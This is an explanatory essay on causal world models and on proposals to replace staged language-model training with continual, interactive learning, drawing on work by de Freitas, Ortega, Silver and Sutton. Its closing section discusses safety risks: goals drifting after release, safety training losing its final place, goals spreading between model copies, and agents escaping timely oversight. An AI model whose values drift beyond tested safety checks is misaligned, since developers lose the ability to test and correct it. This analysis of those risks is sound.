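A model of what actions do can still leave out causal links between other things. If two variables always change together, knowing the effect of every action may not reveal which one causes the other. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) showed when an agent must know these links too. The agent in the paper makes a single decision, such as judging a patient's risk. It is told how its environment has changed and must choose well without retraining. For example, a doctor who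 moves to a ward where every patient has already had some treatment needs to know how the treatment affects the disease and how the disease causes the symptoms.

They proved that, in almost all environments of this kind, if an agent responds optimally to every such change, its choices are enough to reconstruct the full causal model of everything that affects its success. In the proof, they mix two changes in varying proportions and find the point at which the agent switches decisions. Each switching point gives an equation for the unknown probabilities. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be lost. They also reconstructed causal models from such choices in 1,000 random simulated environments, each with two hidden variables.

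The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* points out that the agent receives a description of each change directly, while real agents have to work it out through their senses. The post also objects to the term "world model", because the proof shows only that an outsider can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses one internally. The original theorem also excluded tasks in which the agent's decision changes the environment, which include most of reinforcement learning. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a similar result for those tasks.

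These theorems assume an agent that is already robust or competent and prove what such an agent must know. They don't show that reinforcement learning will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt themselves noted that training across many environments gives an agent a reason to learn causes, but that it will fail if its experience doesn't contain enough information to identify them.

Training an explicit world model doesn't guarantee that it learns cause and effect either. Models that predict well often represent causal factors poorly, according to *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026), which adds a component that forces the model to organize its variables as causes and effects. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) instead changes the agent's behaviour, making it curious enough to intervene where it is unsure of the causal links. The agent coped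 well with unfamiliar situations in synthetic tasks and with the changing dynamics of a simulated or physical robot arm. Both projects add causal learning as a separate goal, which would be unnecessary if ordinary training reliably produced it.

### A comparison in language models

The closest test of de Freitas's question for language models is *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025), which compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on causal problems. Lu, Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models of three sizes a full description of ten linked variables and asked for a probability. The questions were about observing a variable, setting it, or what would have happened if it had been different. In reinforcement learning, most of the reward depended on getting within 0.01 of the correct answer.

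When the training and test questions were of the same type, reinforcement learning did better than supervised fine-tuning on observations and interventions, but only in the models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model stopped working through the problems and guessed the answer. Supervised fine-tuning did better on counterfactuals at every size. Where reinforcement learning helped, the models made fewer errors in their derivations, including the mistake in the door example of confusing an intervention with an observation.

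This modestly supports the claim in the thread. The models trained by reinforcement learning wrote out their reasoning, while those in the main supervised comparison gave only the answer. That difference matters a lot. A 32-billion-parameter model that reasoned without extra training beat a fine-tuned one that answered directly. Lu and colleagues also supplied the causal links in every question, so the models learned to calculate the effects of interventions without intervening or discovering causes themselves.

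## The 2026 proposal to replace staged training with one stream of interaction

On 7 June 2026, de Freitas posted that the field was at a local minimum in how it trains models, though not in the architectures it uses. In optimization, a local minimum is a point from which every small step makes things worse, even though a better point exists further away. He called the usual sequence of training stages "a Frankenstein multi-stage approach" and announced that an entry on the blog love4all.ai, "Continual, interactive, causal agents", set out an alternative.

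No copy of the entry's text has turned up, so the available sources are the post, de Freitas's replies to other people, and a one-sentence summary in Backlist's *AI training is stuck in a Frankenstein multi-stage local minimum*. According to the summary, continual interaction and causal training should replace pretraining, post-training, reinforcement learning and tool scaffolding (the code developers write around a model so that it can use other software). This is a third party's paraphrase, but it is consistent with the post.

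Pim de Witte, who runs General Intuition, a startup that trains agents on video-game clips, replied that the idea was world models. De Freitas answered that it was about interactive training and environments, and that it would work with different architectures. The two ideas are distinct, since developers can train a world model on recorded footage without letting it act, and can train an agent by interaction without training it to predict anything. In practice, interactive training may still produce a world model, because Richens and colleagues proved that an agent competent at enough long-range goals has one implicit in its policy.

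De Freitas also said that developers could parallelize the training. Pretraining is fast partly because all the text exists in advance, so a model can process thousands of passages at once. But an agent has to wait for the result of each action before it can take the next. Running many copies in many environments would make up for some of this waiting, but not where each result is slow to arrive, as in a drug trial.

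De Freitas credited the idea to joint work with Pedro Ortega and conceded that it was "still not very developed or properly tested".

### Ortega's version of a single stream

De Freitas worked on the 2021 delusions report by Ortega and colleagues. The closest thing to a written-out method for the proposal is the March 2026 report on imitation. Ortega wrote that report alone, so the blog entry may differ from it in the details.

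In Ortega's scheme, an agent and the world take turns writing symbols into one shared stream, and a rule called the gate determines who writes next. An action is everything the agent writes before the gate switches, which could be a sentence, a software call or a whole experiment. The world writes observations, such as replies, test results, demonstrations or rewards.

The agent considers many hypotheses, each a program that predicts the entire stream, including the agent's own actions. Observations from the world increase the weight of the hypotheses that gave them a high probability, but the agent's actions leave the weights unchanged because they are interventions. The agent acts by Thompson sampling, which means it draws a hypothesis at random according to the weights and writes what that hypothesis predicts next. It needs no separate policy and no objective to maximize.

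Suppose the world supplies a series of questions with their answers, and then a question without one. The agent fills the gap by predicting the answer, as it could have done for all the earlier questions. But if some signal told the agent beforehand which gaps it would have to fill, it might learn only what answers look like when the world supplies them. Its own past answers wouldn't help, because they don't count as evidence. Ortega therefore has the gate flip a hidden coin at each gap.

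Staged training seems to break this condition. Pretraining documents look different from chat requests, and the model writes its own answers only to the requests. That could be a reason to prefer a single stream, although large models do carry a lot over from the documents to the requests.

Ortega's theorem also gives a number. Suppose every gap has one right answer and the coin assigns a gap to the agent with probability ρ. Over an endless run, the expected number of wrong answers is at most

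ρ / (1 − ρ) × C, where C = −log w.

Here w is the weight the agent initially gave to the program that really generates the world's side of the stream. If each extra bit of program length halves the starting weight, a program of 1,000 bits gives C = 1,000 × log 2, or about 693. An agent that fills half the gaps will make at most about 693 mistakes on average. The limit falls to 77 if it fills a tenth of them and rises to about 6,200 if it fills nine tenths.

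The program has to describe everything the world outputs as well as the behaviour the agent is supposed to learn, so C would be astronomically large for anything like real life. The theorem shows that the idea is coherent, but it falls far short of showing that a neural network trained this way would beat one trained in stages.

### Mixing the signals

The stages exist partly because they use different kinds of information. A text of 1,000 tokens gives a model 1,000 targets to predict. A preference compares two whole answers. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, and averages about 0.14 bits if the model succeeds only 2% of the time. A single environment would have to supply all of these in the right proportions. With too much text, the rewards would have little effect on the model, and with too little, the model would seldom succeed and would have few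 rewards to learn from. Developers now train on each signal in a separate period, with its own dataset and learning rate.

Ortega's scheme deals with the difference in kind by treating text, preferences and rewards all as observations in the stream. It doesn't settle their proportions, which appear in the theorem as ρ. In the example above, ρ changed the limit on mistakes by a factor of 81. Ortega also suggests that training should start with basic patterns and conventions, because otherwise too many hypotheses would fit what the agent has seen. If this curriculum began with text and ended with tasks, it would look a lot like the stages de Freitas wants to replace. The differences would be that the same learning rule applies throughout and that learning doesn't stop.

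### The era of experience

Other researchers had been arguing for a stream of experience for some time. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton predicted that agents would soon learn mostly from their own interactions, over months or years, and that human data would become a small part of what they learn from. They thought developers had nearly used up the human data that can still improve a strong model, and that imitation can't produce discoveries people haven't made yet.

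Their main example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, and generated another hundred million by interacting with a program that checks proofs. This is good evidence that a system can generate a thousand times more data through experience than people gave it, but weaker evidence for dropping staged training, because AlphaProof learned from human proofs first and had a checker that is never wrong.

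De Freitas shares Silver and Sutton's emphasis on interaction and continual learning, but if the blog entry follows Ortega, they probably disagree about reward. Silver and Sutton want agents to maximize rewards that come from the environment. An expert who rates a health assistant's advice is guessing at its effects, so the assistant can never learn to give better advice than the expert can recognize. A reward based on the user's resting heart rate some months later doesn't have that limit. Ortega's agent may ignore reward altogether, and maximizing it is just one of the patterns the agent can learn. The surviving posts don't show what role de Freitas would give reward.

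Silver and Sutton also suggested that a neural network combine signals from the environment into one reward, in proportions that depend on the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and gradually adjust the mixture based on the user's reported satisfaction. The proportions would be learned rather than fixed, but a user who is satisfied with bad advice would make them worse.

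Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with a former student, Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), Sutton complained that "the weights never change" once people start using a language model. Neither founder objected to pretraining itself. Javed said developers could do as much of it as they liked, and Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning should work together. De Freitas's proposal is more radical because it would remove the separate training stages as well as the point at which learning stops.

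Sutton and Javed were much harsher about artificial data. Sutton called it "a big mistake" because the world is vastly more complex than any program written to imitate it. Javed added that people have to decide which artificial data is any good, so human expertise remains the bottleneck. The interviewer objected that self-driving car companies had done well by training mainly in simulation. Javed replied that teams of engineers had to keep correcting those simulators against the real world, and that an agent should learn and correct its own simulator. The need for human expertise could also count against de Freitas, whose approach depends on environments that somebody has to build. How serious a problem this is depends on how much of the interaction would take place in those environments rather than with real software and real people, which the posts don't specify.

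Another obstacle, a technical one, is catastrophic forgetting, in which updating a whole network on one new example can damage what it had already learned. Javed said that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, avoids this by collecting data from many users and updating its autocomplete model in one batch. Javed considered this real continual learning, but inefficient, because anyone trying to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data. De Freitas's parallel training might have the same drawback if all the copies share one set of weights.

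Sutton said forgetting is "totally curable" and described two remedies. In the first, each weight in the network would have its own learning speed, which the network would also learn, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives. In the second, an algorithm called continual backprop would keep adding new units with random weights. The second remedy addresses a related problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes unable to learn over long training. Amii, the Alberta institute where Sutton is a fellow, reported that the researchers who studied loss of plasticity think the field must solve it to reach human-level AI.

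Sutton and Javed hope to combine the remedies over the next couple of years, so "totally curable" is a forecast. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported a less cautious forecast, that continual learning would be "solved in a satisfying way" during 2026. Javed doubted that developers could apply the new algorithms to an existing model, because the network has to learn how to learn from the beginning.

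Javed used the same image as de Freitas, saying that the field is "stuck in a local minima". Javed argued that large laboratories depend on their products and can't adopt a new approach that will do worse before it does better. This plausibly explains why nobody has switched, but it also makes the claim hard to test, because Javed expects the first results to be disappointing.

### Experiments on the order of the stages

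Some recent experiments change when reinforcement learning begins. In *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (February 2026), researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them from mathematical data. They saved copies along the way and trained each one further in three ways: with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, with reinforcement learning alone, and with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used GRPO and rewarded correct final answers.

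After only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from about 2% to about 18%. From around 10 billion tokens on, it beat fine-tuning and roughly equalled the two-step method when the model had one attempt per question, even though it used no worked solutions.

Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs improved a lot and others hardly at all, even though only the random seed differed. The team ran four seeds on the early copies and reported the best, so the 18% is a favourable figure. A good run and a bad run could also have almost identical rewards during training and then score very differently on new questions. A system that learned from a single stream would need something other than its rewards to detect this.

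On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, reinforcement learning alone improved scores by 5% to 10% but never matched either method that used worked solutions. The two-answer example in the section on imitation and reinforcement would suggest this result for problems the model almost never solves.

More attempts per question are a possible remedy, and the team compared 5 with 64. If the model succeeds on 2% of attempts at every question, it will get at least one right answer about 10% of the time with 5 attempts and 73% of the time with 64. That is about 7.5 times as often for almost 13 times the work. In the team's tests, the model learned more from each question with 64 attempts, but 5 gave more improvement for the same computing power early on. Both usually ended up at about the same score.

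The most encouraging result for de Freitas concerns the variety of the model's solutions. When the team fine-tuned the model first, reinforcement learning made single attempts more reliable but slightly lowered the chance that at least one of 32 would be right. Without the fine-tuning, it improved both. The researchers suspected that a model mostly refines solutions it has already seen, but must find its own if it hasn't seen any. The extra stage seems to have limited what the next one could add, which is the kind of poor fit between stages that the word "Frankenstein" suggests.

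*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which followed in July, is about how to divide limited computing power between pretraining and reinforcement learning. It uses chess, where a model has to plan several moves ahead and a program can check every move exactly. Earlier studies had found that the gains from post-training can level off as developers put more computing power into both stages. According to the paper, this need not mean the stages conflict. The gains may level off simply because a model that already solves 90% of its problems can improve by only 10 percentage points. If that is the only reason, developers can improve the present approach by dividing computing power better, without abandoning it.

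Both projects keep pretraining and reinforcement learning as separate stages, so they test the order and size of those stages, not a single stream. The February team listed mixing the two objectives during pretraining as future work. A fair test of de Freitas's idea would train two copies of the same network with the same computing power, text and tasks, one in stages and one with everything interleaved, then compare how well they handle new tasks and further learning. For now, the evidence favours starting reinforcement learning earlier than usual. It doesn't support starting without imitation, since even the best early run came after 4 billion tokens of text.

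### Safety checks on a model that keeps learning

Developers test a model before release, for example to see whether it will help someone make a weapon. The results apply to the weights they tested, so if the model keeps learning after release, its users will soon be using weights that nobody has tested.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two main consequences of continual learning: a model's goals and values could change after release, and safety training would lose its "last-mover advantage". Safety training can currently come last, so no later training undoes it. De Freitas's proposal would have this problem in full, because a single stream has no end at which to put safety training.

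The post gives three ways in which goals might change. Developers would have less control over what a model generalizes from its experience. An agent that thinks about its own objectives might revise them to make them more consistent. Goals could also spread between copies through shared memories or training. These are arguments rather than observations, but the third has some indirect support from Koghuashvili's experiments, in which copies of a small model picked up, from another model's answers, a habit of rationalizing.

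A lot depends on whether users share the same updates. If each of a million users has a personal version, as Javed would like, developers can't realistically test all million sets of weights. If the developer pools the data and updates one model, as Cursor does, some of the personal learning is lost, but the developer can repeat the safety tests before each update and hold back a version that fails. Developers could also let test copies learn for a long simulated period before release and watch how they change, although Sutton's point about the size of the world applies to those simulations too.

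Silver and Sutton acknowledged that agents which act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and that systems which move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. But they thought an agent that keeps learning could notice that it is upsetting people and change its behaviour, and that developers could gradually correct a badly chosen reward before it did much harm. A fixed model can't adapt to people's reactions in this way, but both corrections depend on the agent learning the right thing from those reactions, and it is uncertain what an agent will learn after release. They also expected the slowness of physical experiments to limit how fast AI could improve itself, but this would do little to slow an agent that works only with software.

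De Freitas has described their aim as AI aligned with compassion and freedom. The surviving replies about the proposal cover architecture, parallel training and the lack of testing, but not safety checks. Without a final training stage to add compassion, an agent would have to learn it from the stream and keep it as the stream went on. Ortega's theorem does not ensure this. It limits only how far the agent strays from what the world would have written, so an agent that meets the guarantee will be cruel if the world's side of the stream is cruel.
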